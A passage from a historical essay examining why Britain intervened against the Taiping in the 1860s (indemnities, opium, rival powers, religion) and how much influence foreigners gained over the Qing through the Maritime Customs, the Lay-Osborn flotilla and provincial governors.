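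The argument more plausibly explains why London approved what Hope had done. From March 1862 ministers accepted each new step in China while the American war was hurting British industry, and they may have been less willing than usual to risk another market. Cabinet papers or private letters in which ministers discussed the two wars together would make the case much stronger.

### The Qing indemnities

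Britain's share of the indemnity owed by the Qing was eight million taels, or about £2.7 million. By Chappell's figures, that was more than the value of a year's British manufactured exports to China. If the Taiping had taken Shanghai, the payments from its customs revenue might well have stopped.

That gave Britain a clear interest in defending the port, but there is hardly any direct evidence that officials acted on it. The indemnity cannot explain Bruce's original decision to protect Shanghai, which he made five months before the convention fixed the sum. Gregory does not treat the indemnity as a separate motive. The closest thing to contemporary testimony comes from the critic cited by Uhalley who attributed the attack on Ningbo to the port's customs revenue, but who was mainly concerned with which Chinese side would get the money.

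### Opium

Lin-Le and Colonel Sykes, two of the intervention's fiercest critics at the time, blamed the opium traders for it, and many later historians have agreed. About one-sixth of British revenue in India came from selling opium, which the Qing had legalised in 1858 and the Taiping banned.

Chappell notes that the more recent historians S. Y. Teng, Han Ming and Cui Zhiqing have suggested that the Taiping ban on opium caused concern in London about Britain's balance of trade with China. The concern would have been reasonable, because by Gregory's figures Britain imported £12.1 million of goods from China in 1862 and exported only £3.1 million, excluding opium. Sales of Indian opium helped cover the £9 million difference. Without them, Britain would have had to find more silver or more buyers for its own goods.

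Gregory looked for evidence that British officials or merchants feared the Taiping ban on opium and found almost none. Sir John Bowring, Bonham's successor as governor of Hong Kong, predicted in 1854 that it would probably be as ineffective as the Qing bans. The head of Jardine, Matheson & Co. wrote in 1856 that the rebellion was unlikely to interfere with demand for long, because dealers knew how to find other routes. When the firm's agent in Shanghai heard that people were smoking opium in Nanjing, he commented that this would "probably swell their numbers considerably".

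Visitors to Taiping territory also reported that the ban was failing. In 1859 a Cantonese smoker in Nanjing told Wade that a third of the city's people used opium, though not openly. The missionary Griffith John, who was sympathetic to the Taiping, found in 1860 that both soldiers and chiefs at Suzhou smoked it freely. But Lin-Le insisted that the Taiping beheaded every offender. Gregory suggests that discipline may have been stricter in Li Xiucheng's forces, which Lin-Le knew best. Li's army was also the one threatening Shanghai, so the ban may have been enforced more strictly near Shanghai than in Nanjing.

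The officials responsible for India's revenue worried about income from opium, but mainly because of competition from opium grown in China. In October 1861 Sir Henry Bartle Frere, a member of the Governor-General's council, wrote that this competition made at least half of the opium revenue insecure. He thought the rebellion was helping for the time being, because it had made life and property unsafe in some of China's poppy-growing districts. In April 1862 Samuel Laing, the council's finance member, saw no reason to doubt that Chinese demand would keep up despite "Wars, Rebellions and fluctuations". Laing called for intervention in an 1863 pamphlet, but his argument was about the damage to British trade in general. Sir Charles Wood, the Secretary of State for India, was less confident about the revenue, but he thought a fall would be "beyond control" and did not urge action against the Taiping.

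Opium probably had little effect on the decision to intervene, though Gregory's conclusion that opium interests had "nothing whatever to do" with it is stronger than the evidence allows. The evidence about India supports him strongly, because much of it comes from private letters in which officials had little reason to hide the motive. It bears less directly on the argument of Teng, Han and Cui, since the men responsible for Indian finance could be calm about their own revenue while others in London worried about the balance of trade. The letters from the 1850s are also weaker evidence because they were written before opium was legalised, when traders had no legal market to lose. Even so, British traders had sold opium through Chinese smugglers for decades and expected to do so again if necessary.

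### Russia and France as rivals

Some biographers and historians have argued that Britain changed its policy because Russia might help the Qing first. Russia had offered the Qing naval support, and the British ambassador in St Petersburg reported to London on possible Russian moves. But Gregory finds no alarm in the response of the Foreign Office, where officials understood how hard it would be for Russia to send effective help to the Yangzi.

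In July 1862 Bruce wrote that the Russians, too, were unlikely to do much to improve the Qing forces in the north, because a well-armed China "would require to be treated with management" and would be less likely to give way over territory. He thought France and Russia were both readier than Britain to see European empires expand into China, so he concluded that Britain should do as little as possible in the civil war, in case its involvement encouraged them.

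Britain's refusal to join the French clearance plan of January 1861 supports this reading. If British officials had feared that France would gain influence by fighting the Taiping alone, they would have had good reason to take part. Gregory thinks Britain would probably have intervened if another power had. But no other power had intervened on its own by the time Hope attacked, so a general fear of rivals can explain only a little of what Britain did.

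### Religion and the French missions

Gregory finds that religion hardly affected British policy, although officials sometimes called the Taiping blasphemers. They did not much mind whether a Christian or a "heathen" government ruled China, as long as it was stable and let trade grow. Bruce objected to the Taiping religion mainly because he thought most Chinese would never accept it, which made a lasting Taiping government unlikely. He told Russell in June 1862 that foreign governments would serve Christianity in China best by "abstaining from protecting it", and Russell agreed.

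British missionaries were divided, and their opinions changed. Griffith John and his colleague Joseph Edkins visited the Taiping in 1860 with high hopes, although Bruce tried to stop them. James Legge of the London Missionary Society had known Hong Rengan in Hong Kong and at first hoped Hong could reform the movement. That October, after learning that Hong Rengan had taken several wives, Legge wrote that China's salvation seemed unlikely to come from the Taiping. But he still thought the British and French had been wrong to fight them at Shanghai.

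Religion mattered more in French policy, because France claimed to be the protector of Catholic missions in China. It had entered the war against the Qing in the 1850s over the execution of a French missionary, Auguste Chapdelaine. In their 1860 convention with France, the Qing promised to return churches and other property that the authorities had taken from Catholics, so France had its own reason to want a government in Beijing that would keep this promise. The Taiping had drawn their Christianity largely from Protestant tracts and set out to destroy religious images, so French missionaries had little reason to expect better treatment from them.

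This makes religion a plausible reason for France to prefer the Qing, but it does not show why French troops fought where they did. In 1860 France was fighting the Qing to force these religious concessions while also defending Shanghai from the Taiping. Its soldiers also had French residents and property in the city to protect. Religious aims probably explain France's general policy in China better than they explain its campaigns around Shanghai and Ningbo.

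### American aims

The United States sent no regular army to fight the Taiping. Its citizens fought for pay in Ward's force, and its merchants mainly wanted the river trade. *Up the Yangzi*, an article published by Cambridge University Press, describes how Augustine Heard & Co. and its American rivals ordered steamers in the hope of dominating the Yangzi. Trade on the river recovered after the Taiping defeat, but by then the American Civil War had diverted the ships they needed. The article concludes that both civil wars harmed American commerce.

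The American minister, Anson Burlingame, had few ships or soldiers to spare, so he had good reason to favour joint action by the treaty powers, which would protect American access to the ports without an American army. He promoted a policy of co-operation among Britain, France, Russia and the United States that respected China's territory. He described this policy in a despatch of 20 June 1863, which soon caused embarrassment in London. Baxter told the Commons on 20 May 1864 that Bruce had joined the other envoys in a memorandum complaining about British officers in Qing service, and that the Foreign Office had suppressed it while the American Congress received a copy. Hansard records that six days later another MP asked whether Bruce had sent Russell a despatch to the same effect as Burlingame's. Layard replied that there was "considerable misapprehension" about the supposedly suppressed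 document.

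## Why keep the dynasty instead of ruling China or accepting the Taiping?

British officials came to support the Qing largely because they had ruled out the alternatives. They did not want to govern China, doubted that the Taiping could govern it, and by early 1862 had failed to stay on good terms with both sides. In principle, they had six options between 1860 and 1862, though hardly anyone argued for the first two.

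| Course | Who favoured it | Why it lost |
|---|---|---|
| Annexation or partition | No British minister; critics feared Britain would drift into it | Cost, and the example of India |
| A new emperor chosen by the allies | No known advocate in the British government | The allies wanted a treaty from the existing court |
| Accepting the Taiping as the dynasty's successors | Meadows; Sykes and Lin-Le sympathised | Officials expected anarchy |
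| Dealing with two governments | Hope in 1861; some newspapers | Neither side could give up the treaty ports |
| Strict neutrality | Missionaries, many merchants, 88 MPs | It might have meant losing Shanghai |
| Limited support for the Qing | Bruce, Russell, Palmerston | Britain adopted it in 1862 |

### The fear of another India

The East India Company had gone to India to trade and ended up governing it. Hendershot (1981), in *The Taiping Rebellion and Sino-British Relations, 1850-1864*, writes that the British feared "another India" in China, because governing was expensive and troublesome. She also thinks they had little to gain from ruling China. India already gave Britain a political base for its eastern trade, and China was not on the way to anywhere Britain needed to defend. Britain's factories, ships and credit made it confident of doing well in any market open to all. China was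 also so large that Britain would have struggled to control the interior.

The Indian rebellion of 1857–59 was still recent, and had diverted troops on their way to fight the Qing. The historian Christopher Bayly argued that the rebellion made the British more cautious and conservative, because they decided they had alienated too many Indian landlords. Wong (2012), in *The Images of the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom*, suggests that this shift also helps explain why the British turned against the Taiping. That is plausible, but Bayly was writing about how the British ruled India. Gregory finds that people in the debates over China mostly used India as a warning against getting involved in another country's internal struggles.

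Opponents of the intervention often used this warning. Lord Naas, a Conservative MP, told the Commons in July 1863 that Britain might find itself with "an Anglo-Chinese protectorate or even perhaps an Anglo-Chinese empire". The Spectator called the policy "the very process by which we conquered India begun over again". The government replied that the comparison was irrelevant because Britain meant to give only limited help. Both sides therefore assumed that Britain should not rule China, and disagreed about whether helping the Qing would lead to British rule.

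### Elgin's choice in 1860

In October 1860 the allies could probably have brought the dynasty down. The emperor had fled, allied troops were at the capital, and the Taiping were winning again on the Yangzi. But the British government had told Elgin not to go that far. In his instructions for returning to China that year, it warned that if he undermined the emperor's authority too much, "the Rebels would take heart" and provincial governors might be unable to put down revolts. The whole empire might then break up, and the bonds of allegiance, once loosened, "might never again be firmly united".

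Elgin was not sure that the dynasty could be saved, or that it deserved to be. Just before he entered Beijing, he wrote to Bruce that the dynasty seemed "tottering to its fall", and questioned whether Bruce should identify Britain with it by moving to the capital. In September the Qing had seized British and French envoys sent to arrange a truce, and some had died from their treatment. Baron Gros, the French envoy, suspected that Elgin wanted to overthrow the dynasty.

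Elgin burned the Summer Palace to punish the Qing court, then made peace with it. Making peace served the purpose of the war, which was to get the treaty of 1858 ratified and carried out. Prince Gong could sign for a government that still had officials in most of the provinces. If the allies had driven him out as well as the emperor, they would have had to find someone else with the authority to commit China to the treaty.

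Gregory's account of the war mentions no British plan to put its own candidate on the throne. Manchu rule depended heavily on the belief that Heaven had chosen the emperor, so one installed by foreign soldiers would probably have needed them to stay in power, and the British government wanted its troops home. The coup of 1861 then gave Britain a court that looked friendlier, without Britain having to install a new emperor.

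Elgin, who had made the peace with the Qing, did not think it committed Britain to their side in the civil war. In December he told Bruce that Britain must never promise to avoid contact with the Taiping on the Yangzi, and wrote that he saw evidence "both of honesty and power" in how they ran the countryside. In February 1861, on his way home, he called the prospect of a permanent European occupation of Shanghai "an evil of great magnitude", though he saw no alternative for the time being. He expected the Taiping to take on all the Qing's treaty obligations in return for British neutrality. Gregory thinks Elgin's kinder view of the Taiping was largely a reaction to his recent treatment by the Qing.

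### The case for the Taiping

Thomas Meadows made the best case for the Taiping from inside the British service. He argued that the recent war had dealt the dynasty its "death blow" and that Britain needed "some other power in the nation to take its place", for which the Taiping were the obvious candidates. Meadows did not want Britain to take direct steps to encourage them, but he thought attacking them would be very expensive and disastrous for British interests. When other foreigners complained that the Taiping fired on white flags, he answered that they were judging Chinese soldiers by Western customs. He also claimed that a long series of proofs showed the Taiping wanted friendly trade, and that their attitude to foreigners was more encouraging than the Qing's.

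R. J. Forrest, a newer member of the consular service, supplied some evidence for this view in March 1861. He travelled overland from Shanghai to Nanjing, through country the Taiping had recently conquered. The conquest had done great damage, but he found life returning to normal. Taiping officials came to the villages once a month to collect money or rice, and people seemed to have confidence in them. Forrest expected the villages around Nanjing to fill up again unless new fighting disturbed them. Gregory points out that Forrest probably had a better view than the interpreters who went ashore at a few river towns, most of them under siege.

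Forrest's report seriously weakens the official claim that the Taiping could only destroy. But he made one journey during a quiet period, and villages could pay their taxes even if Nanjing could not control its generals. Parkes, who was in Nanjing at about the same time, saw "a pure military despotism" with no settled administration. Consular opinion could also change quickly. Early in 1857 Robertson, then consul at Shanghai, praised the Taiping for moderate taxes and just administration, but a year later he reported that the people saw in them "only an exchange of masters".

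Meadows was wrong about the "death blow", since the dynasty lasted another fifty years. But Britain attacked the Taiping against his advice, so the dynasty's survival is not a fair test of his judgment.

Colonel Sykes made the same case in Parliament, where by 1862 he was almost the only member still praising the Taiping. He called them "Reformers and Puritans" and the "National Party", and said they effectively controlled a third of China. That fraction is hard to check, but his argument did not depend on it, since even Hope had called them the de facto government of the districts they held.

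Lin-Le's attack on the Qing drew partly on his own experience as a trader. He describes paying duty on a cargo before taking it to the Yangzi by boat. Fifteen to twenty customs posts along the way then tried to charge him more than the law allowed, and he and a companion drove the collectors off with shotguns. Chinese acquaintances told him that governors leased these posts to junior officials, so complaints went to a man who profited from the posts. Lin-Le was a partisan, and he was carrying goods to Nanjing, which gave Qing officials another reason to stop him. Still, a government that could not control its own customs posts would have had trouble keeping the treaty's promise of a single payment in place of all inland charges. His story is stronger evidence that the Qing were weak than that the Taiping would have done better.

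### Trading with both sides

The *Manchester Daily Examiner* wrote that China was now "two de facto empires" and that Britain should recognise both and trade with both. Faulder (2014), in *Conditional Neutrality, Limited Intervention*, likewise writes that China in effect had two governments for almost ten years. The *Liverpool Daily Post* claimed that the Taiping offered better facilities for trade than the Qing. *The Times*, by contrast, called the Taiping a "travelling anarchy".

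Britain had already tried something like this in 1861 under Hope's agreement, which broke down over the treaty ports.

In July 1861 British consular officials proposed that an allied commission take over Shanghai and collect its customs duties. After paying the indemnities and its own costs, the commission would hold the rest in trust for the future government of China, "whether rebel or Imperialist". This would have removed much of the Taiping's reason for attacking the city. Bruce rejected the plan, as he did other proposals to take the ports from the Qing. The plan was fair to both sides, but it would have made Britain and France the rulers of China's richest port, possibly for years, which was a step towards the direct rule they wanted to avoid.

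### Merchants, missionaries and the Commons

Most opponents of the intervention wanted Britain to leave both sides alone, not to back the Taiping. James Legge, who had lost hope in the Taiping as Christians, wrote in July 1862 that the Manchus had "had their time in China", as the Stuarts had in Britain. He thought Britain should neither hasten the Manchus' fall nor try to prevent it, and should keep "a real, impartial neutrality".

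Some merchants objected more to half measures than to intervention. Alexander Perceval, the head of Jardine, Matheson & Co. in Hong Kong, wrote in June 1862 that Britain should not interfere without at least 10,000 men. The next month the firm told its correspondents in England that the market for imports had improved since the fighting around Shanghai had stopped. James Mackenzie, the chairman of the Hong Kong Chamber of Commerce, wrote to Russell in October 1863 that most of the responsible foreign merchants in China strongly disapproved of the policy and had "no faith whatever" that foreign aid of this kind could regenerate China. Even he accepted that Britain could not now safely or honourably stop defending Shanghai.

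Alexander Michie, a merchant who knew the Yangzi, told Layard the opposite, that the great majority of merchants supported the government. The merchants in the Commons were divided too. On 8 July 1862 James White, who had traded in China for many years, moved that Britain should do no more than defend British subjects who stayed out of the civil war. He lost by 197 votes to 88. Gregory identified 23 current or former merchants who voted, of whom 14 supported the government, as did three of the seven manufacturers he identified. The group is too small to represent British business as a whole, but these votes make it hard to argue that merchants pushed a reluctant government into the war.

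Strict neutrality would have required little of Britain, and Britain claimed to be practising it. In June 1861 Bruce told Hope that the usual rule of staying out of civil wars carried "far more than ordinary hazard" for British trade in China. He also considered using the navy to punish Nanjing if the Taiping threatened a port. Hope disliked this idea because he thought the Taiping would be easier to influence while their capital was within reach of British ships. Neither man found a form of neutrality that would also guarantee Shanghai's safety. When the Taiping came back in 1862, Hope and then the government in London put the city's safety ahead of neutrality.

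The critics still helped to limit the war. One MP reckoned that British forces in China already cost a million pounds a year, as much as an extra penny on the income tax would raise. Palmerston's government had fought the Qing in 1860, and a second large war in China so soon would have been hard to defend in Parliament. Russell assured the House of Lords that Britain did not propose to give the Qing "the whole force of the British Empire".

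### What Bruce wanted from the Qing

Bruce wanted the Qing to keep the treaties without the constant threat of a British fleet. He accepted that force would remain the final guarantee for a long time, but he hoped that if Britain made reasonable demands and behaved moderately, the Qing would gradually come to find the treaties tolerable. He therefore tried to stop British consuls from calling in the nearest gunboat whenever they quarrelled with a local official.

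In March 1862 he told Russell that he would not regret it if a stronger China began "to use bolder language in defence of her just rights". He wrote that the real danger was "the weakness of China, rather than her strength", because it could create a new Eastern Question. He meant that the European powers might compete over a decaying China as they already were over the Ottoman Empire. Two months later he predicted that if the Taiping overthrew the Qing, the empire would break up and its "disjointed members" would look for foreign protection.

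These aims also explain why he wanted to keep British help small. In April 1862 he told General Staveley that it was better to risk trade than to "fight the battles of this Government for it". He wanted Britain to help the Qing organise their customs revenue and train their soldiers, so that they could win their own war. He also wanted the help to go through Beijing, to make the court stronger than its provincial officials.

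This last part of the plan was unlikely to succeed. Zeng Guofan, Li Hongzhang and Zuo Zongtang were winning the war with provincial armies, paid for largely from provincial taxes, and each victory shifted power from Beijing to them. Gregory remarks that Bruce's long-term plans might have done better if the provincial armies had failed, because Beijing could then have raised a new army with Western help.

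Bruce came close to that conclusion himself. Late in 1863 he wrote that Nanjing was "the last place we wish to see taken", because while the Taiping held it, Britain had "a hold both on them and on this recalcitrant government". At other times he talked of withdrawing British aid, and even of handing Shanghai to the Taiping on certain conditions. He wanted a Qing government that was stronger but also more willing to do what Britain asked.

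### Did Britain choose the Qing because it was weak?

According to Gregory, many modern Chinese historians argue that Britain attacked the Taiping because it feared their strength. They describe the Taiping as early nationalists with popular support who, if they had won, would have created a strong government and deprived the Western powers of what they had just gained in the Opium Wars. The Qing were weak and unpopular, so they would give way under pressure. On this view, officials wanted to keep a corrupt dynasty in power because it had signed favorable treaties, and they complained about Taiping anarchy to justify doing so.

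Some evidence supports parts of this argument. In 1850 Palmerston, then foreign secretary, wrote that "half civilized" governments such as China's needed "a Dressing every eight or ten years" to keep them in order. Hendershot quotes this as an example of Palmerston's swagger, but it also describes fairly well what Britain did in 1842 and 1860. During the civil war, Britain mostly sold the Qing its old muskets and kept back its newest rifles and guns. Bruce's letter about Nanjing, read without his other letters, would look like proof that he wanted to keep the Qing weak.

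"Weak and compliant" can mean three different things, however, and the evidence for them is not the same.

The Qing's advantage over the Taiping was that they had already signed a treaty. In January 1861 Bruce told Wade that Britain's business was "to work the Treaty through with this Government while it stands". Wong writes that refusing to recognise the Taiping was believed to be a strategic move to protect the treaties, which seems right as a description of this motive. Willingness to sign did not favour the Qing, who gave in only after the allies had marched on their capital. The Taiping looked at least as willing, since they agreed in 1861 to let British ships through their territory and Elgin expected them to accept the whole treaty.

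Western officials most often compared the Qing and the Taiping on whether they would be **able to enforce** a treaty on their own officials and subjects, and this comparison counted most against the Taiping. Bruce complained that the Qing often could not enforce their treaties, but he thought they might become able to with help. He did not believe this of the Taiping, because he saw no way for a regular government to grow out of their movement. The officials' evidence was weakest on this comparison. They relied on Harvey's reports from Ningbo, gave little weight to Forrest's, and judged the Taiping mainly by places where a war was going on.

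A government may also be **too weak to resist** the power that imposed the treaty, as the Qing clearly were in 1860. Gregory accepts that Britain would have opposed any Chinese government strong enough to throw off the treaties, though he thinks such a government seemed a very remote prospect at the time. But this weakness doesn't explain why Britain preferred the Qing to the Taiping, because British ships and guns could beat both. It would explain the preference only if officials had believed the Taiping were likely to become much stronger, and they repeatedly wrote the opposite.

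Another problem with the argument about weakness is that the Qing were accommodating partly because they were losing a civil war. Prince Gong defended his concessions to foreigners by arguing that if the Qing did not make them allies, the rebels might use them instead. After Nanjing fell, *The Standard*, a London newspaper, doubted whether Britain should celebrate, because the emperor had been "wonderfully complaisant" while he had an enemy in the field. *The Times* also expected the Qing to become less tractable. If Britain had mainly wanted a compliant dynasty, it would have had good reason to let the war drag on. Bruce saw the advantage of a longer war, but Gordon and his army kept helping Li Hongzhang end it.

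The evidence suggests that Britain preferred the Qing to the Taiping because the Qing had signed the treaties and seemed more likely to be able to carry them out. Britain had been able to get the treaties because the Qing could not resist it, and officials probably assumed that this weakness would last. Bruce wanted the Qing to be strong against rebels, disobedient governors and rival empires. He did not expect them to use that strength to cancel the treaties, and he never had to decide what he would do if they tried.

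### How far to trust the despatches

Most of the evidence about British motives comes from the officials themselves, and some of it deserves suspicion. Bruce knew that ministers might have to defend his actions in Parliament, and the government published many official reports on the rebellion, so he was unlikely to write that he wanted to keep China helpless, even if that was his aim.

Gregory argues that calling the fear of anarchy a pretext means dismissing a large body of detailed evidence as dishonest. Officials had been describing the Taiping as a source of anarchy since about 1854, long before Britain had an intervention to justify. He also notes that the British stayed neutral when rebels challenged the government of Japan, which had also signed treaties with Britain. Private letters, which are more useful than despatches on this question, support him too. Bruce complained to his brother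 about the "ignorance and arrogance" of the Qing government, which he would be unlikely to do if he were pleased to have found a pliable one.

These letters make it very likely that Bruce sincerely feared anarchy. They are less useful for detecting beliefs that everyone in the service shared. If no official could imagine China becoming strong enough to reject the treaties, none needed to write that it should stay too weak to do so. British letters also cannot show whether the Taiping would have governed badly.

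Officials' actions when their aims conflicted are a better test. In December 1861 Bruce helped the Qing restrict trade on the Yangzi and accepted the anger of British merchants, which supports his claim that he wanted a government able to defend its rights. But the restriction also hurt the Taiping, so it did not force him to choose between a stronger China and British interests. Stronger evidence would have to come from cases in which the Qing used their recovered strength against Britain's wishes.

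## How much control did the helpers gain over the Qing government?

Foreigners gained a lasting say in how the Qing collected duties on foreign trade, and the government in Beijing mostly kept its treaties. But Britain never commanded the dynasty's armed forces and could not make the court reform. It had even less control over the provincial governors, whom the war had made much more powerful.

### The Qing debate over foreign troops

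Officials near the coast wanted foreign soldiers long before the court would consider them. Orbach recounts that in May 1860 the governor of Zhejiang, Wang Youling, begged Wu Xu in Shanghai to ask for foreign help. Wang offered to take responsibility for what he called an infamy and a crime. Wu had been negotiating secretly with the British and French since March. The Xianfeng emperor never agreed, and his fear that foreign helpers would demand concessions was reasonable. British and French armies invaded northern China that summer, and foreign troops who recaptured a city for him might have kept it.

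Prince Gong had to make peace with those armies, and he concluded that the rebels were more dangerous. In January 1861 he and two colleagues sent the throne a memorial in which they compared the Taiping and the Nian to a disease of the vital organs, Russia to a threat close to the body, and Britain to an ailment of the limbs. They advised destroying the rebels first, then dealing with Russia, and then with Britain. Gong had noticed that the British and French left Beijing once they had their treaties, which suggested that they did not want to take over the country, but he still counted Britain as an enemy. The three men also asked for a new office to handle foreign relations, the Zongli Yamen, which the court set up that spring under Gong.

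The court reconsidered using foreign troops after the palace coup, when Li Xiucheng's army was back near Shanghai. On 31 January 1862 officials and gentry from Jiangsu and Zhejiang petitioned for foreign forces. One of the gentry, Pan Zengwei, travelled to Beijing to argue that foreigners should also help to retake inland cities such as Suzhou. Gregory, who follows the debate through Qing records, shows that senior officials accepted only part of this. Zeng Guofan agreed to a joint defence of Shanghai and Ningbo, where Chinese and foreign interests were closely tied. He saw no such shared interest inland, and wrote that if foreigners attacked Suzhou or Nanjing, "failure would lead to ridicule and success to unpredictable difficulties later". Prince Gong objected on more practical grounds. Foreign troops moved faster than Chinese ones and always wanted to press on, but they would depend on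 the Chinese to supply them and garrison the places they captured.

An edict of 25 February described foreign help as something to borrow until Chinese reinforcements reached Shanghai. Gregory thinks this was partly a way to save face. In practice, the Qing government let foreigners defend the ports, sell it arms and provide officers, but it did not want a large foreign army inland or foreign garrisons in recaptured towns.

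These limits held fairly well, partly because Britain wanted much the same ones. Bruce had insisted on Qing garrisons for the towns around Shanghai, and London did not want to pay for a war in the interior. The limits therefore don't prove that the Qing could have stopped Britain from going further, but they do count against the Marxist accounts that, according to Gregory, generally describe the court as accepting foreign aid without qualms. The historian Ueda Toshio's statement that the court "reflected, feared and doubted again and again" fits the evidence better. Even Li Hongzhang, who gained more from foreign help than any other Qing commander, complained in October 1863 that the British and French had poured troops into Shanghai in the hope of becoming "masters of the situation".

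### Threats and training

British officials tried to attach conditions to their help. In May 1862 Bruce told Prince Gong that unless the Qing improved their own forces at the treaty ports, he would recommend that Britain defend only the foreign settlements. The same month Russell told Bruce to warn Gong that he would lose all British support if he sanctioned "cruel and indiscriminate punishments".

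Neither threat was very credible, because Britain was defending Shanghai for the sake of its own trade. After the killings at Suzhou, the British government did withdraw the orders that let British officers serve the Qing, but only in March 1864, when the war was nearly over and the Qing had little to lose. Bruce objected that it was unwise to change policy because of one governor's conduct without first asking Beijing for an answer.

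Training Chinese soldiers seemed to offer more lasting influence. British officers began drilling Qing troops at Tianjin early in 1862, and later did the same at Shanghai. Bruce did not fear that these troops would one day fight Britain. He told Russell that the more the Chinese learned about Western warfare, the more clearly they would see their own deficiencies, while even a moderate improvement would let them put down rebels. Other Qing officials shared Li Hongzhang's distrust of foreign training, and General Staveley complained that they sent him too few recruits and that those they sent were poor.

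In 1863 Staveley proposed that Britain take over the Ever Victorious Army, provide its officers and pay for it from the Shanghai customs. This would have given Britain its own army in China at Chinese expense. The Foreign Office refused to consider the proposal. Staveley also suggested a Chinese force of 10,000 men under European officers, which Bruce called "neither practicable nor expedient". In both cases British officials declined more control, so the Qing did not have to resist it.

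### The Maritime Customs

The Maritime Customs gave foreigners a permanent place inside the Qing government. It began in Shanghai, where members of a secret society, the Small Swords, seized the Chinese city in September 1853, and the Qing official who ran the customs fled to the foreign settlement. British and American merchants signed bonds promising to pay their duties later, but the British authorities eventually cancelled the British bonds, and the Americans paid only part of what they owed. For a time Shanghai was practically a free port. In June 1854 the British, American and French consuls agreed with the same official that foreign inspectors would oversee the collection of duties.

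The tariff rules of 1858 allowed the Qing to extend this system to all the treaty ports. Horatio Nelson Lay, a former British vice-consul who had been an inspector at Shanghai, became Inspector General in January 1861. When he went home on leave that summer, Robert Hart, a young Irishman who had also left the British consular service, took charge.

The foreign staff examined cargoes, calculated what each merchant owed and kept accounts, but they did not hold the money. Merchants paid their duties into a bank under a Chinese superintendent of customs, and Qing officials decided how to spend what was left after the indemnities. The customs service's power came largely from its records. Under the old system, a local official could collect much more than he reported, with no good way for Beijing to find out. The inspectors gave Beijing a separate account of what each port should have received.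 They could not stop an official from misusing the money later, as Li Hongzhang found when he investigated Wu Xu.

Britain and France were each due a fifth of the customs revenue for their indemnities, and they could use the same accounts to check that they received it in full. Both therefore gained from an efficient customs service until the debt was paid off, around the beginning of 1866. Beijing then claimed this two-fifths of the revenue, which gave the central government a regular income while the provinces were keeping much of their own revenue.

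Hendershot describes the customs under British supervision as indirect financial assistance to the dynasty. That fairly describes the effect, but the money was Chinese, and the foreigners contributed only more reliable collection. Histories usually put customs receipts at about five million taels in 1861 and more than eight million in 1865, though growing trade and the return of peace must explain part of the increase.

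British merchants did not always find the service helpful, because it made them pay duties they had often avoided under the old system and helped the Qing enforce river rules they disliked. In 1864 Hart reminded his foreign staff that they worked for a Chinese service and that the Chinese paid them. He came to advise the Zongli Yamen on many subjects besides trade, but he could not make it follow his advice. The Qing could also dismiss an Inspector General, as they had Lay.

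### The Lay-Osborn flotilla

Foreigners in the customs service suggested that the Qing buy a modern steam fleet. In March 1862 the Qing government asked Lay, who was still in England, to buy the ships and hire crews. Bruce and the British government supported the plan. They wanted the fleet to suppress piracy and stop foreign smugglers on the Yangzi, so that Britain could keep fewer warships in China. Many people also expected the fleet to fight the Taiping, and Gregory notes that they saw it as a substitute for using the Royal Navy against the rebels. On 30 August an Order in Council, a decree of the British Crown, authorised Lay and Captain Sherard Osborn, the naval officer he had chosen as commander, to recruit British subjects.

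In January 1863, without the Qing government's approval, Lay and Osborn signed an agreement in England about who would command the fleet. When Lay returned to China and presented it, the Zongli Yamen rejected it and proposed very different terms.

| | Lay's agreement with Osborn | Qing terms of July 1863 |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Osborn, for four years, with authority over all European-built ships in Qing service | A Chinese commander-in-chief, with Osborn as his deputy |
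| Source of orders | The emperor only, through Lay | The governor or governor-general wherever the fleet was operating |
| Power to refuse orders | Lay could decline to pass on orders he thought unreasonable | Neither Lay nor Osborn had this power |

Lay argued that provincial officials would misuse a European force and then cast it aside "without any permanent good either to China or Europe". He had some reason to fear this, because Ward's employers had used their force for private profit as well as for fighting. But his solution would have let a customs official decide which of the emperor's orders the emperor's navy obeyed. The fleet would also have been of little use to Zeng Guofan and Li Hongzhang, who were fighting the war on the Yangzi, because it could have ignored them.

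Osborn reached China in September with eight vessels and refused to serve under the governors. In mid-October he announced he would disband the force. The British did not want the ships sold on the China coast, where the Taiping or agents of the American Confederacy might buy them, so Osborn's men took them away. The Qing dismissed Lay in November and made Hart Inspector General.

Bruce understood why the Qing objected, but he approved of Osborn's refusal to take orders from provincial officials. He told Russell that the flotilla was only one of several proposals for strengthening the central government that the Qing had been unable or unwilling to carry out. He predicted that if Britain had forced the Qing to accept the flotilla, they would have sent it against Nanjing and then let the provincial authorities ruin it with their intrigues.

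The flotilla is the clearest test of how much control the Qing would give up in return for foreign help. The Qing were still fighting a civil war and had already paid for the ships, but they chose to have no fleet rather than one they could not command. Britain had the power to insist on Lay's terms but did not. The Qing might have been less firm two years earlier, when they needed the ships more. By October 1863, Zeng had been besieging Nanjing for more than a year, and Gordon and Li were closing in on Suzhou.

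### The rise of the governors

On 6 November 1863, as the flotilla broke up, Bruce told Russell that "the hopes of centralizing authority" in Beijing were becoming "more and more faint". The war had moved power to Zeng, Li and Zuo Zongtang, who paid their armies partly from likin, a tax that provincial officials collected and largely controlled.

British officers had helped this process along. In the quarrel over Burgevine, the British generals in Shanghai had sided with Li against both the court and their own minister in Beijing. Bruce complained that using British officers in this way had "invigorated the pernicious system of provincial independent Government". This also made it harder for him to settle disputes by protesting in Beijing, because a governor who could ignore an edict about Burgevine could do the same with edicts about the treaties. Russell saw no objection to British officers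 leading provincial troops, and Gregory thinks the Foreign Office never fully understood why Bruce cared so much about where the help went.

In a letter to Elgin of the same day, Bruce criticised Lay's plans for the flotilla and remarked that a rebel-held Nanjing gave Britain a hold on the "recalcitrant" Qing. Wade had gone further that July, when he wrote to Gordon that he would not be sorry if Gordon took no more places. He thought the Qing would organise their army as systematically as the customs only if the rebels frightened them enough, and that they needed "not our force but our wisdom". Gordon captured Wujiang about a week later. Both letters show that British diplomats knew how much of their influence depended on the rebellion, but not that anyone tried to prolong it.

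The governors were powerful, but they did not break away from the dynasty. Zeng disbanded most of the Hunan Army soon after Nanjing fell, partly to reassure a court that had reason to fear him. Li kept a large part of his army, which helped to defeat the Nian in 1868. The court could still appoint and transfer governors, and it moved both Zeng and Li to other provinces in the following years. But it needed their soldiers and taxes, so it usually had to bargain with them over how to use both.

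Li and Zuo were also more willing than many officials in Beijing to adopt Western technology. Li set up an arsenal in Shanghai in 1865. The next year Zuo began a shipyard near Fuzhou and hired Prosper Giquel, the former leader of the Ever-Triumphant Army, to run its European staff. The governors preferred this kind of foreign help, in which foreigners worked under contract for a Chinese official who could dismiss them.

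### The co-operative policy

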